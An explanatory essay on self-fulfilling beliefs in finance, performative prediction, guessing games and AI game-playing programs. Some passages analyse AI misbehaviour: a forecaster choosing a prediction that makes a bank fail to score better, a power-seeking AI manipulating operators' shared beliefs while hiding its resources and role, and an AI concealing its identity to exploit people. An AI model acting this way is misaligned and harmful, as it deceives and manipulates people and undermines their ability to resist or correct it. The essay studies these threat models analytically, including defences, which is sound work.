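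Share prices can also affect the companies they are meant to value. If investors overvalue a company's shares, it can raise its earnings per share by issuing new shares at the inflated price, which for a while seems to justify that price. Property booms involve a similar loop. Lenders treat the value of a house as independent of how easily people can borrow, although easy credit pushes up house prices. Higher prices mean fewer defaults, so lenders relax their standards and prices rise again.

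Soros divides a typical boom and bust into stages:

1. Earnings start to rise, but investors haven't yet noticed.
2. Investors notice, and their expectations strengthen the trend.
3. Earnings or expectations falter. If the boom survives, people become more convinced.
4. Expectations move further and further from reality, until people recognize that they were mistaken.
5. In a "twilight period", people go on buying although they no longer believe in the boom.
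6. The trend turns down and prices crash, faster than they rose, because people who bought with borrowed money have to sell.
7. Pessimism goes too far, and prices partly recover.

The fifth stage matters most to anyone hoping to exploit a boom, because a false belief can keep moving prices after most people have privately given it up. But the theory doesn't imply that anyone can control the process. Soros expects actions to have unintended consequences and says a boom can end early at any stage. His theory therefore supports Morgenstern's pessimism about forecasting at least as well as it supports the idea that a skilled manipulator could direct a boom.

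Critics have complained that the theory is neither new nor testable. Soros largely concedes that it isn't new. He names Keynes, Merton and Popper among those who recognized reflexivity before him, and says his ideas deserve attention because economists had ignored something so obvious. *Soros's reflexivity concept in a complex world* (Davis, 2013), however, credits him with an analytical contribution, explaining reflexivity by connecting the two functions in a pair of feedback loops.

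The second complaint is more serious. The stages have no set dates or sizes, and if a boom can end early at any stage, it is hard to say what course of prices would refute the model. Soros admits that his theory is pseudo-scientific by Popper's strict standard, but he says the same of the theory that markets are efficient, and he claims that his own explains crashes better. He also points to his record as an investor, but this is weak evidence, since a successful investor may owe his profits to luck or to skills that have little to do with his philosophy. Frydman and Goldberg (2013), in *Fallibility in formal macroeconomics and finance theory*, offer a more promising answer, which is to build mathematical models that allow for fallibility and can still be tested empirically.

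### Bank runs and currency attacks

Economists had meanwhile modeled how a belief can confirm itself. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) showed that a sound bank can have two equilibria, one in which depositors keep their money in the bank and one in which they all withdraw it.

For example, suppose a hundred people each deposit $1, and the bank puts the money into projects that pay $2 per dollar after two years but only $1 if the bank sells them after one. The bank promises $1.20 to anyone who withdraws after a year. If only the 25 people who need cash early withdraw, the bank pays out $30. The remaining $70 grows to $140, and the other 75 depositors get about $1.87 each, so anyone who doesn't need cash early does better by waiting. But once 67 people withdraw, those who wait get less than $1.20. If everyone tries to withdraw, the bank can pay only 83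 of them, so a depositor who expects a run is right to join it.

Diamond and Dybvig also explained how to prevent runs. If the government insures deposits, depositors lose nothing by waiting, so a credible guarantee can stop a run without the government paying anything.

Currency pegs, under which a government promises to hold its currency at a fixed rate, have the same weakness. In an example from Obstfeld (1996), in *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features*, two traders each hold 6 units of the local currency, which they can sell to the government for its foreign reserves. Selling costs a trader 1. If the reserves run out, the peg breaks and each unit of reserves that a trader bought gains half a unit in value. There are three cases:

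- With reserves of 20, the traders cannot break the peg even together, so neither sells.
- With reserves of 6, either trader can break it alone, so it falls.
- With reserves of 10, the peg falls only if both sell. Each then buys 5 units of reserves and makes 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, but a trader who sells alone loses 1.

In the third case, there are two equilibria, one where both traders sell and one where both hold back, and the government's finances don't determine which will happen. If one trader could sell first and the other could see it, the other would profit by following, so the first could choose the outcome.

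### How private information can leave one outcome

A theory with two possible outcomes can't predict when an attack will come. Morris and Shin (1998), in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, traced the problem to the unrealistic assumption that all traders know exactly how strong the peg is and know that the others know it too. They proved that if each trader has her own slightly inaccurate estimate, only one equilibrium remains.

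In a simplified version of their model, θ is the share of all speculative capital that must attack to break the peg. A peg with θ below 0 falls without an attack, and one with θ above 1 survives any attack. A trader pays t to attack and receives 1 if the attack succeeds.

A trader whose estimate of θ is well below 0 attacks regardless of what she expects others to do. A trader with a slightly higher estimate knows that many others probably have estimates that low, so she attacks too, and the same reasoning applies to traders with still higher estimates. Similarly, traders with estimates well above 1 never attack, which discourages those whose estimates are just below theirs. The two chains of reasoning meet at a single cut-off, below which traders attack and above which they don't. Each step leaves fewer possibilities, unlike in Holmes and Moriarty's chase, where each step reversed the previous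 answer.

The critical strength, θ*, follows in two steps. When θ = θ*, the share of traders who attack is just enough, so a share θ* of them have estimates below the cut-off. If errors in either direction are equally likely, a trader whose estimate is exactly at the cut-off gives the attack a probability of 1 − θ* of succeeding. She must be indifferent between attacking and not, so

1 − θ* = t, or θ* = 1 − t.

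If attacking costs 0.4, a peg will fall if breaking it takes up to 60% of capital and survive if it takes more. A forecaster who knew the peg's strength, θ, and the cost of attacking, t, could predict the outcome, even though it depends on what thousands of people believe about one another.

The result holds only if traders' private estimates are precise compared with the information they all share. A dramatic public event, which everyone knows everyone else has seen, can make both outcomes possible again. Morris and Shin stress that the amount of information matters less than how public it is. Traders who each know that a currency is sound may still attack it if they aren't sure the others know.

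### The pound in September 1992

Britain joined the European Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM) in October 1990 and committed to keeping the pound above about 2.78 German marks. German interest rates rose after reunification, and Britain had to keep its own rates high during a recession to support the pound. On September 8, 1992, Finland gave up its currency peg, and Italy devalued the lira the following weekend. On September 16, the Bank of England spent billions of pounds' worth of reserves buying its own currency, while the government raised interest rates from 10% to 12% and announced a further rise to 15%. Speculators kept selling, and that evening Britain suspended its membership. The pound fell by more than 10% against the mark within weeks. The Treasury later estimated that this cost the public £3.3 billion.

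Soros's Quantum Fund had bet about $10 billion against the pound, and made about $1 billion. The bet was enormous for one fund, but London's foreign exchange market handled roughly $300 billion a day, and banks, companies and other funds were selling pounds too. Italy also left the ERM that week, so other currencies were under pressure too. Soros has said that the pound would have fallen without him.

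His fund probably added to the pressure and may have brought the date forward, but there is little reason to think the peg would have survived without it. Morris and Shin cite research finding that the ERM had been "ripe" for attack for at least two years, about as long as Britain had belonged to it. The events fit either the second or the third of Obstfeld's cases. In the second, the peg had already become too weak to survive, so the attack needed no leader. In the third, somebody still had to start the attack, and a large fund could have done so.

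Soros also wasn't a very visible leader at the time. The dealers who handled his fund's orders could see them, but newspapers didn't report the size of its bet until late October.

### What a visible large trader changes

Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues (2004), in *Does One Soros Make a Difference?*, added a single large trader to Morris and Shin's model. Suppose that a peg breaks if 60% of capital attacks, and that one trader holds 40%. He can't break it alone, but once the others see him attack, they need to add only 20% of the total, a third of their own capital.

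Seeing the large trader sell can change the small traders' decision. Suppose that attacking costs half of what success pays, and that a small trader thinks any share of the others, from zero to 100%, is equally likely to join. Before the large trader sells, she puts the chance that the required 60% will attack at 40%, which is too low to justify the cost. After he sells, only a third of the rest need to join. She puts the chance of that at 67%, so she attacks. The other small traders reason the same way, and the peg breaks. If he had sold in secret, she would still have put the chance at 40% and stayed out. The attack would have failed, and he would have lost money.

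His influence also depends on how well informed the others believe he is. The table uses Corsetti and colleagues' formulas to calculate the critical strength θ* for a trader with 40% of the capital when attacking costs 0.4. A higher θ* means that stronger pegs fall. Without a large trader, θ* would be 0.6.

| Large trader's information | All trade at once | He has visibly attacked | He has visibly held back |
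| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Much better than the others' | 0.76 | 1 | 0 |
| Much worse than the others' | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.36 |

A powerful actor makes no difference if he is much less informed than the others and nobody sees him move. If he is much better informed and moves first, the others ignore their own estimates and copy him. They follow him because he has good information and will lose money if he is wrong, so his size no longer matters.

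A large actor can also protect a peg, as the bottom right entry shows. When the large trader visibly holds back, only pegs that need 36% of capital or less will fall. Corsetti and colleagues assume that the trader profits from a devaluation, but point out that a pension fund with large investments in the country might prefer to prevent one.

Evidence from real crises is less clear. At the height of the Asian crisis in 1997, Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, quarreled publicly with Soros over the role of speculators. Corsetti and colleagues report that an international study group could not agree on whether large traders had played a pivotal part, and that an earlier study by the International Monetary Fund had concluded that hedge funds moved later than other investors. Statistical studies found that large traders' positions helped predict how much exchange rates would fluctuate,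 but found no consistent evidence that those trades made money.

### Forecasters who make themselves right

A forecaster can influence people as a large trader does, if enough of them act on what it publishes. Performative power, a concept that Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner introduced in 2022, measures how far a firm can change people's behavior through its choice of algorithm. For each choice f, let dᵤ(f) be the distance between what person u does now and what she would do if the firm chose f. The firm's performative power over n people is then

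P = max over f of (1/n) Σ dᵤ(f).

If a video site could change its users' viewing by at most two hours a week on average, its power over their viewing time is two hours a week. A site with few users can have great power over them but very little over the public as a whole.

Performative power limits what a forecaster can gain by steering people toward predictable behavior. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the loss of a new model θ, which replaces a current model φ, into two parts:

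Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

Learning can reduce the first part, and the part in brackets is the effect of steering. If moving a person's data by one unit changes the loss by at most L, that effect is at most L × P in either direction. A forecaster with almost no performative power can therefore improve its score only by learning about people, but changing them may be easier for a forecaster with a lot of it. In an example from Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, a recommendation model predicts that a visitor will like a video and therefore displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely.

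An AI rewarded only for accurate forecasts can come to prefer some outcomes to others. Suppose a bank fails 10% of the time if the AI publishes a forecast of 10%, because depositors stay calm, and 97% of the time if it publishes 97%, because they rush to withdraw their money. Each forecast matches the failure rate it produces. But the near-certain failure is easier to predict, so the average squared error is about 0.03 for the 97% forecast and 0.09 for the 10% forecast. The AI therefore scores better by publishing the forecast that makes the bank almost certain to fail. Nobody could detect this by comparing its forecasts with what happened, because banks would fail as often as it predicted.

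The AI may also score better by exaggerating, as the forecaster of the biased coin did. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules*, simulated this incentive and found that the best-scoring forecast was often more than 5 to 10 percentage points away from what the forecaster believed. For questions with two possible answers, they found scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close as one likes to a fixed point if the forecaster's influence is limited. They proved that no scoring rule can do this for questions with three or more answers. In the bank example, a rule that rewards fixed points wouldn't exclude the ruinous forecast, because that forecast is also a fixed point.

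The incentive depends on how developers train the system. If they score it only on questions whose answers were settled before it made its forecasts, influencing people can't improve its score. The danger arises when it publishes forecasts, people react, and developers then reward it for having been right. Even then, it can change the outcome only if enough people see its forecasts and believe them.

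### Prediction markets as a test case

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price is a public estimate of the event's probability. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, asks when these prices also change the outcome. He expects a self-fulfilling effect to be most likely when the price is public and easy to understand, price changes last, people consider the market credible, no rival forecast gets as much attention, and the people responding are mainly donors, journalists and officials rather than ordinary voters. A self-defeating effect is more likely when a candidate looks certain to win, because supporters may stay home while opponents become more determined.

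Nechepurenko combines some of these conditions in an index. He multiplies a measure of how far a price change persists by a measure of how one-sided the trading is, and then by one minus a measure of how concentrated it is among a few traders. He applied the index to three events in the 2024 US presidential campaign, using prices from Polymarket, the largest of these markets:

- After the June debate between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, the estimated probability of a Trump win rose by 11 percentage points, but four hours later it was only 2 points above its starting level. The index is about 0.15.
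- After the attempt to assassinate Trump in July, it also rose by 11 points, and the rise lasted. The index is about 0.68.
- After Biden withdrew, it fell by 4 points amid heavy trading in both directions. The index is about 0.22.

He predicts that only the second change was strong enough to coordinate people's behavior. But he estimated the index partly from other researchers' verbal descriptions and had no direct figures for concentration. He also did not measure whether donors or journalists responded more to one change than to another, and he says the size of any effect is still unknown. The familiar examples are also inconclusive. On the day of the Brexit referendum, betting odds implied about a 75% chance that Remain would win. Like the forecasts of a Clinton win later that year, those odds may have made supporters complacent, or they may just have been wrong.

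Nechepurenko's comparison of three markets is more worrying, because Polymarket, the most widely quoted, was also the least accurate. In research by Clinton and Huang that he cites, it predicted 67% of its 2024 contracts correctly, against 78% for Kalshi and 93% for PredictIt, a small market that had long limited each trader to $850. Nechepurenko adds that Polymarket's price had the most influence during the summer, when a modest trade could still move it a long way. That was therefore also the cheapest time for someone to make an outcome look inevitable. The index might not expose such a person, because one-sided trading raises the score, and a trader who splits his orders among many accounts looks like many traders.

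Nechepurenko also suggests, though he calls the idea speculative, that AI systems could strengthen these effects, since many of them may read the same price and react within moments.

### Influence without exposure

An AI system seeking power might use beliefs in the same way. Suppose its attempt fails if 60% of the people who run power stations and data centers refuse to cooperate, and each of them will refuse only if she expects enough others to. If the system convinced them that most would give in, it could win against people who could have stopped it. It wouldn't have to predict each person's decision, because the shared belief would make their decisions easier to predict.

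But this works only through other people's beliefs, so they must see something and find it credible. A system that hides its existence can't lead by example the way Corsetti and colleagues' large trader does. It could hide while it builds its resources and reveal them later. Corsetti and colleagues note that a trader has a similar reason to build his position discreetly, since prices move against him if others notice. Once the system has revealed itself, though, it can't go back to being unsuspected, and it has to succeed before people organize against it.

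It might instead spread the belief and hide only its own role. The depositors in Merton's story didn't need to know who started the rumor, and a purchase on a prediction market changes the price without revealing the buyer's name. But anonymous claims are easier to dismiss. The small traders follow the large one because they know who he is, what he probably knows and what he stands to lose, and they would know none of this about an anonymous source. A market price seems credible without a name behind it, but anyone who thinks it is wrong can bet against it.

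People defending themselves can use shared beliefs too. A credible promise that enough others will refuse would reassure the operators, as deposit insurance reassures depositors. A public threat from the system could even help the operators, because each would know that all the others had heard it.

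## Beauty contests and how many steps ahead people reason

Each of those operators has to guess what the others will do while they guess what she will do. The theories described so far mostly assume that people can follow this reasoning to its end. Since the 1990s, economists have tested that assumption with a game based on a remark by John Maynard Keynes.

Keynes, in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize goes to the reader whose choice comes closest to the average preferences of all the competitors. A reader who wants to win ignores her own taste and picks the faces she thinks the others will pick. But they are doing the same, so she has to guess what average opinion expects average opinion to be. Keynes called this the third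 degree, and believed that some people practiced the fourth, fifth and higher degrees.

Keynes wanted to explain why expert investors don't correct the mistakes of ignorant ones. If an investor thinks a share is worth 30 but expects the market to value it at 20 in three months, it makes no sense for her to pay 25 for it today. Professionals therefore use their skill to foresee changes in the market's valuation slightly before everyone else. Keynes thought that investing on long-term forecasts was harder and riskier, and that anyone who succeeded at it would only look rash. He relied on his own observation of markets and gave no data on how many steps ahead investors actually reason.

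Logic alone can't solve Keynes's contest. If everyone expects everyone else to choose the same six faces, those faces win, whichever they are.

### Guessing two thirds of the average

In the version that economists use, each player guesses a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is the player closest to two thirds of the average. Unlike Keynes's contest, this game has only one equilibrium, in which everyone guesses 0. The target can't be above 66.7, two thirds of 100, so nobody has a reason to guess higher. If everyone sees this, nobody has a reason to guess above 44.4, then 29.6, and so on until only 0 is left. If everyone guesses 0, the target is also 0, so nobody gains by changing.

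Level-k reasoning describes players who stop partway. A level-k player gives the best reply to players who reason one step less:

- Level 0 picks a number at random, so the average is 50.
- Level 1 expects an average of 50 and guesses 33.3.
- Level 2 expects an average of 33.3 and guesses 22.2.
- Level 3 expects an average of 22.2 and guesses 14.8.

In general, level k guesses 50 × (2/3)ᵏ, which gets closer and closer to 0.

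Level-k players assume that everyone else is exactly one step behind them, which is odd. In a related model, the cognitive hierarchy, players expect a mixture of all the lower levels. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) describes both models. Suppose there are three level-1 players for every two at level 0. A level-2 player then expects an average of 0.6 × 33.3 + 0.4 × 50 = 40 and guesses two-thirds of that, 26.7, instead of the level-k guess of 22.2. Extra steps also change the guess less than in level-k, because a player who thinks further ahead still has to allow for people who don't.

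### What people guess

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran the game with groups of 15 to 18 students at the University of Bonn. They had about five minutes to decide, and the winner received 20 marks. No one guessed 0 in the first round. ChessBase's *6000 chess players took part in our beauty contest* gives the target in her experiment as 24.49, so the average guess was about 36.7.

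In 1997, three newspapers and magazines ran the contest for their readers, who had one or two weeks to think. *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* analyzed the results, first as a working paper (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) and later in the *American Economic Review* (Bosch-Domènech, Montalvo and colleagues, 2002).

| Publication | Entries | Average guess | Winning number | Prize |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
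| Financial Times (UK) | 1,476 | 18.91 | 13 | Two tickets to New York or Chicago |
| Expansión (Spain) | 3,696 | 25.47 | 16.99 | About $800 |
| Spektrum der Wissenschaft (Germany) | 2,728 | 22.08 | 14.7 | About $600 |

In all three contests the most popular guesses were close to 33, 22 and the equilibrium, as level-k reasoning predicts. The Financial Times average may have been lower partly because the instructions included an example in which 20 was the winning number. Without guesses above 50, the British and German results were statistically indistinguishable.

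Different groups seem to reason through much the same steps, but the share of people who stop at each step varies. Nagel and colleagues estimated that 38% of the laboratory students were at level 1 and none were at the equilibrium. Among newspaper readers, 11% were at level 1 and 27% were at or near the equilibrium. Among economists, mostly game theorists, the figure for the equilibrium was 55%. A forecaster therefore has to know who is playing as well as how people generally reason.

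### Why the perfect answer loses

The target is two thirds of the average, so the winner is always about one step ahead of the crowd. A player therefore has to work out how many steps the crowd will take. The newspaper averages were near the level-2 guess of 22.2, so a level-3 guess of 14.8 was close to winning. In Bonn, a guess of 14.8 would have been almost ten points too low, and a level-2 guess would have done much better. A guess of 0, the only answer consistent with every player reasoning perfectly, was far from the target in all of these contests.

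Some readers of the German magazine worked this out but misjudged the crowd. Nagel and colleagues looked at 50 entrants whose comments described the whole chain of reasoning down to 0. Of these, 21 guessed between 0 and 1. The other 29 allowed for people who would stop earlier, but most still guessed below 10. A school math class in Göttingen argued over how many readers would follow the chain to its end. One pupil supposed the magazine's readers were quite sophisticated, and the class submitted 0.0228623.

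Entrants who collected data did better. Of the 21 who said they had first tried the game on friends, relatives or school classes, half guessed between 12 and 17, the range that contained all three winning numbers. Only 14% of all entrants guessed in that range. One man ran his own contest on the internet with 150 people who resembled the magazine's readers, and the winning number was 14.81. With that sample and no special theory of human reasoning, he entered 14.2 in the magazine's contest and narrowly lost to 14.7.

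A player may guess high because she reasons badly, or because she understands the game and expects others to guess high. The two-player version separates these explanations, because the lower number always wins and so 0 can never lose, whatever the opponent chooses. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, gave 72 students two contests of this kind. Only 6 chose 0 in both, and 56 chose it in neither. Most of the students had missed something about the game itself, which is more useful to an opponent than a mistaken belief about other people.

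### What changes with repetition

Nagel's students played four rounds in the same groups and saw everyone's guesses after each round. The guesses fell toward 0 as the rounds went on.

Suppose the average guess in the first round is 36.7, and in each later round everyone guesses the previous target. The targets over the four rounds are then 24.5, 16.3, 10.9 and 7.3. In the first round, a forecaster who knows how beginners play guesses 24.5 and wins, while a player who knows nothing about how people play and guesses 0 misses by 24.5 points. If both repeat their guesses in the fourth round, the forecaster is about 17 points too high and the other player is only about 7 points too low.

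A forecaster who also knew how people adjust could keep winning. But the other players have now seen the same record, so any of them could work out the pattern too. Her advantage is largest when she knows the situation well and the other players are new to it.

### Language models as players

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, asked 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for a guess and told them that their opponents were humans, other AI models, or AI models like themselves. Each model answered 50 times for each kind of opponent. For 21 of the models, the median guess was typically 20 against humans and 0 against AI models. The other seven, mostly older or smaller, made no clear distinction or gave odd patterns. GPT-3.5 Turbo's median was 50 and GPT-4.1 nano's was 0 against every kind of opponent.

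Kim takes the difference as a sign of self-awareness, but it is not nearly enough to show that. The prompts called the game by its usual name, and a model could have learned from its training text that people guess well above 0. *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (2025) describes an experiment with disguised instructions, meant to make models rely less on analyses of the game in their training text. It hardly matters for forecasting whether a model reasoned its way to 20 or remembered it when people have written about the situation, but it would matter a great deal if nobody had.

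A guess of 20 is also only roughly right. It would probably not have won any of these contests, because it is too low for Nagel's students and too high for all the newspapers. The models may also have misjudged each other. The 21 models' guesses against other AI models averaged 5.39. In a single contest with all those guesses, the target would have been about 3.6, and a guess of 4 would have beaten 0.

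More capable models might play less like people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) hypothesizes that larger models start with lower guesses and, beyond some size, reason toward the equilibrium instead of toward human play. Kim's results suggest that most recent models can correct for this when told in the prompt that their opponents are human. But nobody actually played against them, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would do over several rounds with people who adjust to them.

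### How people play against language models

If people guess differently when they know they are playing against an AI, an AI that has learned from games between people will misjudge them. In 2024, Barak and Costa-Gomes tested whether people do guess differently. They had 72 students play a three-player contest for a £3 prize, once against two other students and once against ChatGPT and Claude. The average guess was 29 against students and 23 against the models. Half of the students guessed lower against the models, by 18 points on average, while 38% guessed higher, by about 7 points.

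Much of the change came from students who chose 0. Three did so against other students and eleven against the models. Six of those eleven said that a language model could reason its way to 0. Another four expected the models to cooperate so that everyone could share the prize.

The evidence for a lower average is weaker than it appears from the raw figures. Every student played the models after playing people, and practice alone tends to lower guesses. In one of the four sessions, students played the matching contest against people first, with no practice. Without that session, the difference between the averages falls from 6 points to 4.1 and is no longer statistically significant. The increase in zeros, from 5.6% to 16.7% of guesses, is less affected, but it also falls just short of statistical significance. Barak and Costa-Gomes also report that the strongest reasoners were the most likely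 to switch to 0, but they give the size of that group as 12 in one place and 17 in another, so this finding needs checking.

The students were wrong about their opponents. The researchers had asked ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 for their guesses beforehand, and both had answered 50. Any lower guess, including 0, wins against two opponents who guess 50, so overrating the models didn't hurt the students' chances. People reacted to a reputation for intelligence that these particular models didn't deserve. Current models would probably guess much lower, and people now have far more experience with them, so the size of the reaction in 2024 is weak evidence of its size today.

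So some people probably change their guesses when they know the opponent is an AI, and the change is large for a minority. An AI could measure this reaction and allow for it, as a public forecaster can allow for the effect of her forecast. It could also conceal that it was playing, and people would then guess as they do against one another. Secrecy would therefore help an AI use what it has learned from human behavior, although in this experiment the advantage was a few points on a scale of 100.

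### From a guessing game to a contest in earnest

The stakes in these experiments are tiny, and a student with five minutes to think and £3 to win may not try very hard. The newspaper contests partly address this concern, because people with a week or more and several hundred dollars at stake showed the same steps, though more of them reached the equilibrium. Similarly, when Nagel and colleagues let students take the game home for a week, about 7% chose the equilibrium, compared with none of the students in Bonn. More time and bigger prizes might make people harder to exploit, but there is no sign that they remove the pattern.

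A bigger difference is that the winner predicts an average. The average of 3,696 guesses is much easier to forecast than any one of them, since individual mistakes largely cancel out. These results are therefore somewhat encouraging for an AI that needs to know how a whole population would first react to a surprise. The spread of individual guesses would matter more if the AI's plan depended on what one engineer or minister would do, and the newspaper contests included people at every level of reasoning from 0 to the equilibrium.

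The players also had little reason to resist being predicted. Nobody loses anything in a beauty contest because someone else predicted the average, so nobody needs to randomize their guess or look for a spy. Still, a few entrants tried to change the game. In Spain, one participant emailed friends asking them to enter 100, to raise the average so that his own high guess could win. The attempt had little effect, since raising the average by one point would have taken about 50 extra entries of 100. But a forecaster who relied on level-k reasoning would not have expected it. People who believed that an AI was trying to take control from them would have much stronger reasons to organize.

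These experiments are good evidence that people facing a new problem stop reasoning well short of the equilibrium, and that someone with data on similar people can profit from this. They give little reason to expect the profit to last once people knew they had an opponent and had time to learn. Poker is a harder test because its players lose money whenever an opponent finds a pattern in their play.

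## How predictable people are to machines in games and forecasts

Professional athletes, like poker players, do worse if they are predictable. If a soccer player always aims penalties at the same corner, goalkeepers will soon dive that way. Economists have therefore used sport to measure how well people randomize when a lot depends on it.

### Penalty kicks and tennis serves

A penalty reaches the goal so quickly that the goalkeeper has to pick a side before seeing where the ball is going, which makes it close to a game of matching pennies. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, studied 1,417 penalties from professional games. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Data*, a set of lecture slides, reduce his results to two directions. The kicker's chances of scoring are then:

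| | Goalkeeper dives left | Goalkeeper dives right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kicker shoots left | 58% | 95% |
| Kicker shoots right | 93% | 70% |

If the kicker shoots left with probability k, he scores with probability 0.93 − 0.35k when the goalkeeper dives left and 0.70 + 0.25k when the goalkeeper dives right. These are equal when k is about 38%, and he then scores 79.6% of the time whatever the goalkeeper does. By the same calculation, the kicker's choice of side makes no difference when the goalkeeper dives left 42% of the time. The real kickers shot left 40% of the time, and the real goalkeepers dived left 42%. A goalkeeper who knew the kickers' habit and always dived left would lower the scoring rate only to 79.0%, preventing about one goal in 170 penalties.

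Averages can hide predictable players, but Palacios-Huerta found no detectable difference in how often individual players scored with each choice, and no sign that their choices depended on earlier ones. A kicker usually takes penalties days or weeks apart, which probably makes it easier to avoid a pattern than it is for a tennis player, who may serve more than a hundred times in an afternoon.

Walker and Wooders (2001), in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, analyzed ten tennis matches between leading players, eight of them finals. They treated each player's serves from each side of the court in a match as a separate game, for a total of 40. If both players mix their choices correctly, the server wins equally often with serves to the left and to the right. A difference would mean that the receiver was guarding one side too heavily and that the server hadn't taken advantage. The difference was significant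 at the 5% level in only one of the 40 games, while chance alone would produce about two such results. In that game, at the 1995 US Open, Pete Sampras won 61% of the points when he served left and 85% when he served right.

The samples were small, though. With about 37 serves in each direction, typical of these matches, a gap in any one game would have to be about 22 percentage points to be statistically significant. Walker and Wooders also found that players switched sides more often than they would by chance, which an opponent could exploit. People in laboratory experiments deviate from randomness much more.

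In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) had roughly ten times as many serves for each pair of players. They counted serves at the receiver's body as a third direction and allowed for the effect of recent serves on the next one. By their estimate, Rafael Nadal won 71% of his service games against Novak Djokovic and could have won 91.5% by choosing the best serve on every point. Small advantages add up in tennis, where a server who wins 55% of points instead of 50% wins 62.3% of games.

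That estimate assumes that Djokovic would keep receiving serve as before. Anderson and colleagues don't recommend these strategies to players, because the strategies are completely predictable and receivers would eventually adapt.

Professionals in other sports also make mistakes that slightly hurt their results. In *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, Kovash and Levitt examined more than three million baseball pitches and 125,000 plays in American football. Pitchers threw too many fastballs, football teams passed too rarely, and both switched too often from one type of pitch or play to another. They roughly estimate that correcting these errors could add up to two wins to a baseball team's 162-game season and more than half a win to a football team's season.

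People without this experience are easier to exploit. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008), in *Experientia Docet*, had soccer professionals and college students play an abstract game with the same structure as one the professionals play at work. The professionals played very close to equilibrium and the students did not.

Programs can exploit patterns in how people play repeated rock-paper-scissors. In an experiment that Wang, Huang and colleagues published in 2020, 52 people each played 300 rounds against a program that predicted their next move from their last few. The program beat more than 95% of them. Its edge per round may have been modest, since a program whose win rate is 8 percentage points above its loss rate would win about 95% of 300-round matches. It would have had no edge against a player who chose moves by rolling a die.

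### Winning without studying the opponent

A rock-paper-scissors program has to model its opponent to win, because equilibrium play only breaks even on average, including against someone who plays rock every time. In poker, a program can win by playing near equilibrium and letting people make mistakes. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) explain in *GTO Wizard Benchmark* that a player who makes a reasonable bet too often loses nothing until an opponent notices. But a player who makes a bet that equilibrium play would never include can lose money even to an opponent who isn't paying attention. Poker is complicated enough that people often make such bets.

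In January 2017, Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four leading professionals. It won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, the big blind being a compulsory bet that sets the scale of the stakes. Strong professionals typically win about 5 per 100, according to Provost and colleagues.

In an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Brown recalled giving the professionals a log of Libratus's hands at the end of every day. They still couldn't find a weakness large enough to avoid losing. He also said that top players had long neglected very large bets because they associated them with bad players. *AI Finds A Way* concludes that a strong enough program will exploit patterns in human expectations. Libratus benefited from such patterns without studying the people it played. It worked out its strategy from the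 rules by playing against itself, and used the professionals' bets only to decide which parts of that strategy to refine overnight.

Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, played at tables with five professionals in 2019 and won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5. The minimax theorem does not apply to six-player games, but methods that approximate an equilibrium still worked.

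Stratego is a board game in which each player arranges 40 pieces without showing the opponent what they are. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that reached the level of human experts but was still worse than the best players. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, a program that cost a few thousand dollars to train. It won 15 of 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, drew 4 and lost 1. The games took three weeks, and Niemeijer earned an extra $100 for each win. He knew the program would not adapt to him, so any weakness he found would have remained in the next game.

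Ataraxos tries to identify the opponent's hidden pieces. It learned to do this from games against itself, so in effect it predicts what a copy of itself would be hiding. Its play was strong enough to make up for any mistakes it made in predicting Niemeijer.

Good players still have a better chance against machines in games with hidden information than in chess. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, built a program for an online war game and tested it against the two strongest human players. It beat one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18, so the two players won 26% and 36% of their games. No human could expect to win that often against a leading chess engine.

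General-purpose language models, which are closer to the systems in takeover scenarios, are much weaker at poker and easier to predict. Provost and colleagues, who work for the company behind the poker training tools sold as GTO Wizard, tested language models against the company's near-equilibrium program. The best, GPT-5.3, lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands, compared with 136 for GPT-4. GPT-5.3 reraised an opening raise only with the very best hands, a pattern an observant opponent could exploit. GTO Wizard's program doesn't adapt to its opponents, so one that did might win by more.

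*PokerSkill* (2026) reports newer results against the same program. GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 big blinds per 100 hands on its own and 5.7 with a library of poker skills.

### Diplomacy and the need for cooperation

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. Players need allies to do well, and whether an alliance holds depends on what its members expect of one another. A program that has only played against copies of itself may settle on customs that people don't share, so it can play well against those copies and still do badly with people.

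Cicero, a Diplomacy-playing program that Meta introduced in 2022, predicted what the other players would do using their messages and a model of human play trained on records of online games. In 40 games in an online league, it scored more than twice the human players' average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. The other players didn't know they were playing with a program.

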